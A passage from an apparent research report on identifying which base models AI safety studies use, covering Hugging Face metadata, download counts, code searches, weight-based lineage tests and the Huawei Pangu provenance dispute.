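The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model, and two versions of Mistral Small. The four open-weight models named in the paper therefore come from only three base models. Mistral published only the assistant version of the older Mistral Small, so that version has to stand in for the base model.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's pretraining, so its base model can't be traced further. The team also used GPT-4o as the grader and took the flawed code from an earlier dataset written by Anthropic's Claude. A full record would list both GPT-4o and Claude and mark their base models as undisclosed.

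### Where the trail breaks

Some papers have no public code, leaving only the text to check. Others link to a repository that the authors later moved, emptied or never filled. The code may also load a model from a local path such as "/data/models/llama-ft", which may hint at the model family but doesn't give the size or the parent model. Other programs take the model's name as an input at run time, so the name appears only in a separate script or nowhere.

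Even a complete identifier can refer to different versions of a model at different times. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common faults in code that uses language models, contrasts "gpt-4o", an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a fixed snapshot. Code that uses only the alias can behave differently without being edited, and nobody can later tell which version ran. Open-weight models have a similar problem because uploaders can replace a model's files on Hugging Face. The site keeps a history of the files, so programmers can request one exact version with a "revision" setting, as *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) explains in a study of how open-source projects reuse models.

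Leaving an open-weight model's version unpinned seldom affects a count of base models, because developers who correct a model's files rarely replace them with weights from a different pretraining run. An API alias is riskier because the provider can move it to a model with a new base without announcing the change.

### The base_model tag

The links between models in the table come from the *base_model* field. Each model on Hugging Face can have a *model card*, a text file that describes it, and this field is one of the machine-readable labels at the top. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, uploaders can list one model in the field, or several for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, unless the uploader specifies this. There is no separate category for an unmodified copy like Unsloth's.

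The `base_model` field usually records a model's immediate parent, which may not be a base model. In Hugging Face's example, the field names Zephyr-7B-beta, which is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. To find the base model, one has to repeat the lookup until a page names no parent. This can take many steps, since some family trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. Even then, a page that names no parent may belong to a true base model or to a derivative whose uploader left the field empty.

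Uploaders fill in the base_model field by hand, or their training software does it for them. The field is optional, as is the model card itself, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. The company's staff sometimes help fill gaps. In one case davanstrien, in *Add base_model metadata*, proposed the missing tag for someone else's model, and the owner accepted it. In another, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, suggested the tag to bartowski, who re-uploads other people's models and promised to include it from then on. The record depends on the habits of a few busy uploaders, and a missing tag may mean that the uploader had not yet learned about the field.

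If a model card links to a paper, Hugging Face tags the model with the paper's identifier, and users can list every other model with the same tag. This is a quick way to find models that a safety team released. The list also includes models whose cards link to the paper for other reasons, such as using its method, so the tag is closer to a citation than to evidence that the study used the model.

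### How much of the record is missing

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) proposes a map of all public models, the *Model Atlas*, in which each model is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to its derivatives. Of the more than 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face, fewer than 30% named a parent. Some of the rest may have been trained from scratch and so have no parent to name. A census would need the share of derivatives that don't name a parent, which the paper doesn't give.

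The paper also reports little documentation of other kinds. Fewer than 15% of models list an accuracy score and 8% give license details. The paper is inconsistent about model cards, putting the share of models without one at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found much better coverage a few months later. Of the 1.86 million models they collected data on, 67% had cards. About 610,000 had none, which is fewer than half of 1.5 million (750,000), so the site's growth alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Laufer and colleagues counted every card, including one only 11 characters long. Horwitz and colleagues' higher figure for models without cards may also be out of date, because they cite earlier papers for it.

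A model card can be of little use. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software generated them. Automatic cards may still be as good for tracing lineage, since software that has a record of the starting model can fill in the tag more reliably than a person.

Laufer and colleagues also report that models in family trees nearly always have a card, while models without relatives often lack one. This is partly circular, because the base_model field is in the card, so a derivative without a card will usually look like a model without a parent. They acknowledge that their trees include only the relationships that uploaders logged. The trees treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as the starts of separate families, which matches the definition of a base model used here.

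Popular models have better records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the 2.94 million initially considered. The study used a program that turns each model's page into a standard list of its components and scores how complete the list is. A license appeared for 73% of these models and a training dataset for 39%, but the average score for model-card information overall was only 19.5%. The study doesn't report how often the base_model field was filled in.

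The well-known models that safety researchers test are mostly in this popular 3%, but the models they make themselves often aren't. A team might upload a dozen fine-tuned copies of a model for one experiment, and few people outside the team will download them. If low-download models are as poorly documented as the wider figures suggest, the records will be weakest for the derivatives that safety researchers produce.

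Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025) based their most detailed results on manual annotation instead of the tag, because Hugging Face's own data often omits how a model was made and what it came from. They hired annotators at $25 an hour to record this for 2,875 heavily downloaded models, and reviewed the work regularly to keep accuracy above 90%. This fairly small amount of manual work covered 49.6% of all downloads. A census of safety papers could likewise annotate the few hundred models that appear most often. Horwitz and colleagues doubt that stricter documentation rules would solve the problem, since the rules would not affect the millions of models already online. They would rather recover missing links between models from the weights.

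### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used the tag to estimate which models people build on. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and counted the derivatives that name one of them as a parent. To filter out junk, they included only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads. They also left out copies in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers, because people make so many of these copies for small, popular models.

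Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Llama had fallen to 11%. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the five-download filter, so single months can be misleading, but the long-term trend is much less likely to be an artifact.

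These are shares of the derivatives uploaded in a given month, so the 69% for Qwen is not its share of all existing derivatives. The shares exclude derivatives that have no tag or whose immediate parent isn't on the list of 1,500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is among the tracked models, and if Lambert and Brand credit its derivatives to DeepSeek, Qwen's share as a base model is somewhat higher than they report.

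The figures cover uploads for any purpose, including chatbots, role-play and hobby projects, so they don't measure Qwen's share of safety research. A safety paper from February 2026 also probably started with a model chosen in 2025, when Qwen's monthly share was lower, at 40% or more from May onward. Even so, anyone who surveyed current safety papers and found very little Qwen would need to explain why researchers differ so much from everyone else who fine-tunes models.

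Lambert and Brand's newest data, from May 23, 2026, covers only downloads, where Qwen's lead is less uniform. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a size that many academic groups can afford to run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still first with 152.4 million downloads, compared with 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Why a download is not a use

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for a particular small file, by default the configuration file "config.json". The site doesn't check whether anyone fetched the weights, and it even counts HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. Its exported daily figures are not deduplicated by user, so automated tests that load a model 200 times a day on fresh machines can add 200 downloads a day, even if nobody reads the model's output.

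Some of these automatic requests go on for years. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that few people use for anything else. Access to Hugging Face's internal logs let Longpre and colleagues limit the count to one download per user per day, and they also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Old models still looked implausibly popular, so for many results they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. That filter is sensible for tracking new releases, but it would work poorly for safety research, where people still study models such as GPT-2 long after release.

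Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of its own machines and serve millions of people, and Hugging Face will record one download. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud services do much the same when they keep their own copies. A university group that stores one shared copy of Llama for all its students might produce ten papers from a single download.

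Usage data from outside the repositories can give a different ranking. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten open-weight models that processed the most text each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of that text, Llama had none, and Xiaomi had 27.2%, almost all from a model released the month before. Yet Llama was the parent of about a tenth of new derivatives. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures correlate strongly and show the same broad trends. That seems right for the rise of Chinese models, but the measures can differ widely for individual model families. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier article based on the same project, calls downloads a very noisy metric but the best one available.

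The account that hosts a downloaded model may not belong to its original developer. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads of new models in Longpre and colleagues' data was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%. Longpre and colleagues therefore offer a second way of counting, *recursive model attribution*, which credits each download to the model that the downloaded one came from. This is the right approach for counting base models, but it works only where someone has recorded which model that was.

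### Searching GitHub for the calls that load models

Most Python code that loads a model from Hugging Face calls a function named "from_pretrained" and passes it the model's identifier. A search program can find these calls and match each identifier to a model page.

*PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) is the first large collection of links between GitHub repositories and the pretrained models they use, based on data gathered mainly in July and August 2023. It includes 28,575 repositories that use pretrained models and identifies at least one specific model for 15,129 of them (53%). The 44,337 links lead to only 2,530 models, less than 1% of the 281,638 in the collection. Most public models therefore have no visible users on GitHub, while a small number have very many.

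Later collections are larger or more precise. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traced 12,180 repositories to 3,988 models by analyzing the structure of the code, which excludes names that appear only in comments or in code that never runs. Its team checked 50 of the links by hand, and all were correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, but even that would be much better than the sentence classifiers used on papers. The check doesn't show how many links the method missed. The method takes the model's name from the loading call, so it would probably have missed the name in the settings file of *Emergent Misalignment*. It also discards identifiers that no longer match a page on Hugging Face, including those of models their owners have deleted. *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026) covers more models than either of the others, with 7,325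 models and 372,063 Python files.

None of these collections was designed to find research code, and their filters can exclude it. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and kept only repositories with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks). The code for a typical paper may never get that many. According to the study, a search can also return projects that only mention a tool such as vLLM in their documentation.

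The meaning of "base model" also varies. *Software Dependencies 2.0* groups models into base model families partly by architecture, so models in the same family can have no weights in common. The team relied heavily on model names, but used documentation and their own knowledge for cases such as "anything-4.0-inpainting", a variant of the image generator Stable Diffusion whose name doesn't identify it as one.

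Researchers who read a sample of safety papers by hand could also search every file in the linked repositories, including settings files and scripts. Nobody appears to have done this, so the share of safety papers with a complete trail from paper to base model is unknown.

### Code and text together

Code is most useful for identifying supporting models, such as the attacker, filter and grader that the invented paper in the first section didn't name. It also tends to give a model's exact size and variant, because a program can't load a model from the name "Llama 3" alone.

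However, code often names more models than the team used. A benchmark's settings may list 40 models when the paper reports on 12, and a grader may remain in the code after the team has switched to another. Counting every identifier in a repository would therefore overcount the models used. The paper's results show which models the team studied, so a careful reader would use the text to confirm those and the code to find any others the team used. Where the two disagree, the date of the code can help explain why, since authors sometimes update a repository after publication.

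Some facts about the models used in a study appear in neither the paper nor its repository. If a team's code sends requests to an unofficial reseller, the model that responds may not be the one specified in the code. A downloaded dataset may have no record of which model wrote it. If the code loads a fine-tuned model whose page has no base_model tag, the paper and the repository may both name that model without identifying its parent. The weights are then the only remaining evidence, if someone has published them.

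## Testing descent from a model's weights

Researchers can often identify a model's parent from its weights, even when its page doesn't list one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent in a great many small details, while an unrelated model doesn't. A lineage test measures this resemblance and calculates how likely it would be by chance. The test requires the weights of both models, so it doesn't work on models available only through an API. For those, researchers have developed tests that need only a model's answers.

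### Independent starting points

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started pretraining from independent random weights. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that they did. The test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if the models are independent. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of shared ancestry.

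The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models that began from different random weights are independent even if they learned from the same text. A student model that trained only on a teacher's answers is also independent of the teacher. This agrees with defining base models by inherited weights, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should test as related to Llama-3.1-8B and independent of DeepSeek-R1, its teacher.

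Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, checked this with a different lineage test. They trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even after training on different data, while models with different starting weights showed no significant match even after training on the same data. Test results can therefore differ slightly from the definition of a base model, since two complete pretraining runs from the same starting weights would test as related but produce two base models. This is likely to happen only within one developer's own models.

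### Why shuffled copies give an exact p-value

The first test by Zhu and colleagues relies on a symmetry inside language models. Each layer contains a small network with thousands of *hidden units*, 14,336 of them in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama and similar models, this network turns an input x into

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. The output is a sum over the units, so their order doesn't matter. Anyone can shuffle the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way, and the model will give exactly the same answers.

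The order of the units is also random. The developer draws every unit's initial weights from the same distribution, and standard training methods treat all units alike. If the developer had started with the same units in another order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Training is therefore exactly as likely to produce a shuffled copy as the real model.

This makes it possible to calculate a p-value without training anything:

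1. Measure how similar model A is to model B, for example by the distance between weights in the same positions.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of model A to make many copies, and measure how similar each copy is to model B.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one.

If the models are independent, the real A is one of many equally likely versions, so its rank among them is random. With 99 copies, the real A has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If B is a fine-tuned A, the real A should rank above every copy, because each unit of B is still a slightly altered version of the unit in the same position in A. The calculation is valid whatever data the models learned from and however B was trained.

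With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, which is too high for a census that compares thousands of pairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that needs no copies. It compares every hidden unit in A with every hidden unit in B by the *cosine similarity* of their rows, which is 1 if the rows point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated, then finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely. For a parent and its derivative, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

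The *Spearman correlation* measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner. Statisticians know how r varies when the order is random, so a single calculation converts r into a p-value, which can be extremely small.

### An example with four hidden units

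Suppose each model has one layer with four hidden units, and B is a fine-tuned copy of A. The cosine similarities might look like this:

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 | B, unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.97 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| A, unit 2 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| A, unit 3 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| A, unit 4 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The best pairing matches each unit with the one in the same position, so every dᵢ is 0 and r = 1. Four units have 24 possible orders and only one gives r = 1, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

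If we compare A with an unrelated model C, all the similarities are near zero, and the best pairing might match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of A with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of C. The differences in position are −2, 1, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Of the 24 possible orders, 13 give an r of 0 or more, so the p-value is 13/24, or 0.54.

Even a perfect match is weak evidence with four units, but with 14,336 units a correlation of just 0.1 gives a p-value of about 10⁻³³. The units in each layer can be shuffled separately, so each layer provides independent evidence, and Zhu and colleagues combine the layers' p-values into one.

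### Results on 210 pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related according to public documentation and 141 are independent. For all 69 related pairs, the matching test gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. For the independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

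The related model hardest to trace to its base was Llemma-7B, a mathematics model made from CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2. Its training after Llama 2 covered 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's pretraining. The academic experiment on Qwen3-14B Base described earlier used a tiny fraction of that, so continued pretraining on the scale of that experiment is very unlikely to hide a base model.

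Several results show that names can be misleading. Llama 2 tested as independent of the first Llama, so the two are separate base models despite having the same developer and architecture. Version 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna is related to Llama 2, but version 1.1 isn't, because it came from the first Llama. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama 2-70B, but a count by developer would credit it to Mistral.

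To check for false alarms, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different data order. They compared the copies at four points in training with four statistics. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, and 16 independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about a third of the time. This is reassuring, though the copies had trained on at most 18 billion tokens.

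A raw similarity score can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that the distance between two related models is sometimes larger than the distance between two unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues correctly separated related from independent pairs by comparing the same kind of distance with the distances for shuffled copies.

But a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are independent, because someone could fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units. In the example, if they moved units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of B to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, the pairing would be the same as for the unrelated model C, and r would be 0. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

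### A second test for shuffled or altered models

The second test by Zhu and colleagues pairs the units twice, once using G and once using U. Anyone who shuffles a model has to move the rows of G and U together, or the model's answers will change. For the shuffled B, both pairings would therefore be 3, 1, 4, 2. The test correlates the two pairings with each other instead of with the original order, which gives r = 1. For unrelated models, the two pairings would match only by chance.

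In practice, the test compares how the units respond to the same text, which also lets it compare layers of different widths. However, the p-value is no longer provably exact. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that nobody can shuffle G and U differently without changing the model's output. Still, the p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and those for all the related pairs were close to zero.

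They also tried to defeat the test by replacing the small network in one layer of Vicuna 1.5 with a network twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers. Every replaced layer still matched Llama 2, with a value of about 10⁻²⁶ in the weakest case. This tests one way of hiding a model's origin, and a determined developer might find others.

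The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can show which parts a developer reused. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers Meta had used for the smaller model's 28, and found that the hidden units Meta kept came from all parts of the original layer. In StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a partly different architecture, they found that the word embeddings and some of the attention weights came from Mistral-7B, while other parts of the same layer showed no match.

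The Llama 3.2 result changes the count of base models. Llama 3.2-3B inherited weights from Llama 3.1-8B, so Llama 3.1-8B is the base model of both. A safety paper that finds the same behavior in both models has therefore shown it in only one base model. There may be other such cases. Zhang and Goldstein note that Alibaba's technical report leaves it unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B was made by training Qwen2-7B further.

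### HuRef and the search for a stable fingerprint

A fingerprint is more convenient than a pairwise test because a developer can compute it once and publish it. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) based their fingerprint on the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers. They found that this direction hardly changes after pretraining has converged, even with continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they trained a model to move its weights away from their original direction, the model stopped working properly.

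Shuffling or rotating the weight matrices changes the direction of the weight vector without changing the model's behavior. HuRef therefore uses products of matrices in which such changes cancel out. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), a later fingerprinting paper, gives a simple example. A layer's attention depends on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QKᵀ. Someone could disguise the model by replacing Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, where C is any invertible matrix. The product is then QCC⁻¹Kᵀ, which equals QKᵀ.

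Zeng and colleagues convert the resulting numbers into an image, so that people can compare two models by eye without the developer publishing anything that exposes the weights. A cryptographic proof shows that the developer computed the image honestly. In principle, a company could use this method to show whether two of its API models have the same base model while keeping both models' weights private, but it would have to choose to do so.

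Zhu and colleagues found ways to alter a derivative so that HuRef misses its descent but their second test still detects it. Zhang and colleagues found that HuRef can also produce false positives, because it depends on a choice of input tokens and an accuser can pick tokens that make two unrelated models look alike.

Researchers also disagree about how stable the direction of the weights is. In *REEF* (2024), plain cosine similarity between weights stopped working on a Llama 2 derivative fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens, while REEF's own method, which compares the models' internal activations, still recognized Llemma. But Zhu and colleagues recognized Llemma too, using only its weights. The weights evidently still carried signs of descent, but plain cosine similarity had no good way to tell a weak resemblance from chance.

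Zhang and Goldstein report accuracies of 99.2% for HuRef, 89.2% for REEF and 100% for their own method on LeaFBench, a collection of model pairs with known relationships. In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) report perfect scores for a newer method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. These are good results, but the relationship was already clear for most of the pairs tested.

Ranking models by similarity can be a much less reliable way to identify a model's parent than testing against a specific suspected parent. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) examined the models ranked most similar to 22 of Nvidia's Nemotron models, all with documented Qwen ancestry. Only 20.9% of these neighbors were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalog.

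### Family trees and the direction of descent

The tests by Zhu and colleagues show that two models are related, but not how. A parent and its derivative, or two derivatives of the same parent, can give equally small p-values. Knowing that two models are related is often enough to count base models, because a match with a known base model such as Llama-3.1-8B identifies the lineage. Release dates also help, since a model published in 2024 can't descend from one trained in 2025. For a large group of undocumented models, there may be no known base model to compare against and no release dates.

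In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to reconstruct whole family trees of models from their weights alone. Their method first groups models whose weights are close together, then treats the closest models within each group as likely parent and child. In one tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them.

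Distance is the same in both directions, so the method needs something else to tell the parent from the child. Horwitz and colleagues use *kurtosis*, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For weights w with mean μ, it is

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

They found that kurtosis rises during broad training such as pretraining and falls during specialized fine-tuning. When one model was fine-tuned from another, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the parent. The user has to know which kind of training was used, because the rule reverses for broad training. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

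They tested the method mainly on small image models that they had fine-tuned themselves, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. With full fine-tuning, they recovered three of five trees perfectly and 85% of the links in the other two. When they mixed full fine-tuning with adapters, accuracy was 90% in each tree. It fell to 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

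Most of these errors would not affect a count of base models. It makes no difference whether a model is the child or grandchild of another as long as both are in the right tree, and in the main experiments the method always grouped the models correctly. However, Horwitz and colleagues gave the method the number of trees, which someone counting base models would not know in advance. Their method also assumes that every model has a single parent, which rules out merges.

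### Merged models and a practical scanner

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that compares a model with 37 known base models. The tool combines several published fingerprints, including the weight directions used by HuRef. For a model of 7 billion parameters, it takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes of weights, always from the same positions. This makes it practical to check every derivative in a sample of safety papers.

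The tool reports a parent only if it estimates the probability of descent at 90% or more, and it gives an inconclusive result between 50% and 90%. In a test on real models, it correctly identified the parents of all 13 derivatives and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 unrelated pairs tested, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. That would matter in a census, where the tool compares every model with 37 candidates.

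To analyze a merge, modelDNA uses the fact that most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average. If x₁, x₂, … are the sampled weights of the possible parents and y those of the merged model, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1.

The parents usually come from the same base model and are nearly identical, so their contributions are hard to separate. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by subtracting one model, ideally the shared base, from all the others. This leaves mostly the changes from each fine-tuning, which tend to differ much more than the models themselves.

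The creator of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the samples. It still labelled the result "ambiguous", because the merging method had added so much noise that the fit was no better than for an ordinary fine-tune of a related model. The tool also needs a list of possible parents. If the real parent isn't on the list, the estimated proportions can describe more distant ancestors.

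The exact merge recipe seldom matters for counting base models. The three parents of Monarch-7B all descend from Mistral 7B, so it has one base model regardless of the proportions in which they were merged.

Missed matches are a bigger problem. SOLAR-10.7B's 48 layers all came from Mistral 7B's 32, with some used twice. modelDNA reported no match because the number of layers differed, whereas Zhang and Goldstein's method matched the layers to their sources. A "no match" from modelDNA therefore shouldn't be counted as a new base model until someone has tried a test that can handle different architectures. These methods also can't trace an adapter uploaded without its parent.

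### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

People tend to use lineage tests when a developer denies that its model is a derivative. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had developed itself. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis concluding that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. Developers can turn a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model by copying parts of it and training further, which is called *upcycling*.

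In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves for each model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from first layer to last. They rescale the curves to the same mean and variance and correlate them with another model's. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

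The curves for the feed-forward weights were also similar, and a follow-up on the group's page, *LLM Fingerprint*, found similar patterns in the bias terms, which are typical of Qwen models up to Qwen2.5. According to zhangxinyue (2025), critics also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

Huawei rejected the accusation on July 5. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model, The Decoder reported. The lab acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing another team's code without its weights would explain the copyright notice but not the similar curves.

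It is less clear how much the curves prove. Yoon and colleagues reduce each matrix to its standard deviation, so each curve has only one point per layer. Shuffling the hidden dimensions doesn't change a standard deviation, which makes the test hard to evade that way, but the method also discards the unit-by-unit detail that Zhu and colleagues use to get very small p-values. Neighboring layers often have similar values, which makes the curves smooth, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly even when the models have no common origin. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history.

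Pangu's correlation of 0.927 with Qwen2.5-14B is less striking when compared with the paper's own results for different Qwen models, whose correlations with each other ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. If Alibaba pretrained those models separately, then similar design and training methods can produce a correlation of about 0.9 without any inherited weights. The paper lacks a set of independently trained models that are as similar in design to Qwen2.5-14B as Pangu is.

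The paper also treats the match as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, because Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. This assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. Thirteen trillion tokens is more than 17 times the number used in the further training of Llemma, the hardest case Zhu and colleagues tested.

The statistic works well on ordinary cases. Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6% of LeaFBench correctly, slightly better than HuRef. But they note that the benchmark has no models made by pruning or enlarging an earlier model, and upcycling is a change of that kind. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survives.

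Better tests exist, and Huawei has published the weights needed to run them. Zhang and Goldstein's method looks for a hidden correspondence between two models' word embeddings and calculates a p-value for it. It can compare models with different tokenizers (the systems that divide text into tokens), as Pangu and Qwen have. When Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer and blank embeddings, the method found no significant match after 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, but an extremely significant one after 3.28 billion. They included Pangu among 25 models they compared, but say only that its origin is unclear and stress that the method isn't meant for direct accusations.

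The published correlations are good grounds for suspecting that Pangu inherited weights from Qwen, but they don't establish it. A count should record Pangu Pro MoE's base model as disputed and give totals both with Pangu as a separate base model and with it counted under Qwen2.5-14B.

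## Testing identity and descent from a model's answers

When a model is available only through an API, the only evidence about its origin is what it writes in response to prompts. Researchers use that evidence to test identity, meaning whether the provider is running the model it claims to run, and descent, meaning whether the model started from a particular base model.

A model can descend from another without being the same model. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descends from Llama-3.1-8B, but a company that sold the copy as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be selling a different model. A good identity test should therefore detect the changes that fine-tuning makes, but those changes shouldn't affect the result of a good descent test. Descent tests help when a developer doesn't disclose which model it built on, as with a coding product based on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5.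 Identity tests help when a paper names a model but the researchers used it through someone else's server.

### Counting matching words

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a simple descent test. They send each model incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record only the first token of the continuation. Useful prompts have many plausible continuations. Nearly every model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so that prompt can't separate one model from another. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token:

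μ = matching prompts / T,

where T is the number of prompts.

No particular value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree. In a benchmark of models with fewer than a billion parameters, the pretrained models matched each other on 33% of prompts on average. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the suspect model with *control models* that are known not to be its ancestors. They conclude that it descends from the candidate parent only if it resembles that candidate significantly more than it resembles any control. A standard test for comparing the candidate's match rate μ with a control's rate μᵢ uses

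z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T),

where m is the average of the two rates. A larger z gives a smaller p-value.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts and three controls:

| Compared with the suspect | Matches | z | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 520 | – | – | – |
| Control 1 | 330 | 8.6 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.017 |
| Control 2 | 370 | 6.7 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.025 |
| Control 3 | 450 | 3.1 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |

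Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds must be stricter than the usual 0.05. The Holm-Bonferroni method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on. All three p-values pass here, so the test reports a derivative. If Control 3 had matched on 490 prompts, its p-value would be 0.09 and the test would not report a derivative, even though the candidate would still be the closest model. With the same match rates over 3,000 prompts, that p-value would fall to 0.01 and the test would report a derivative.

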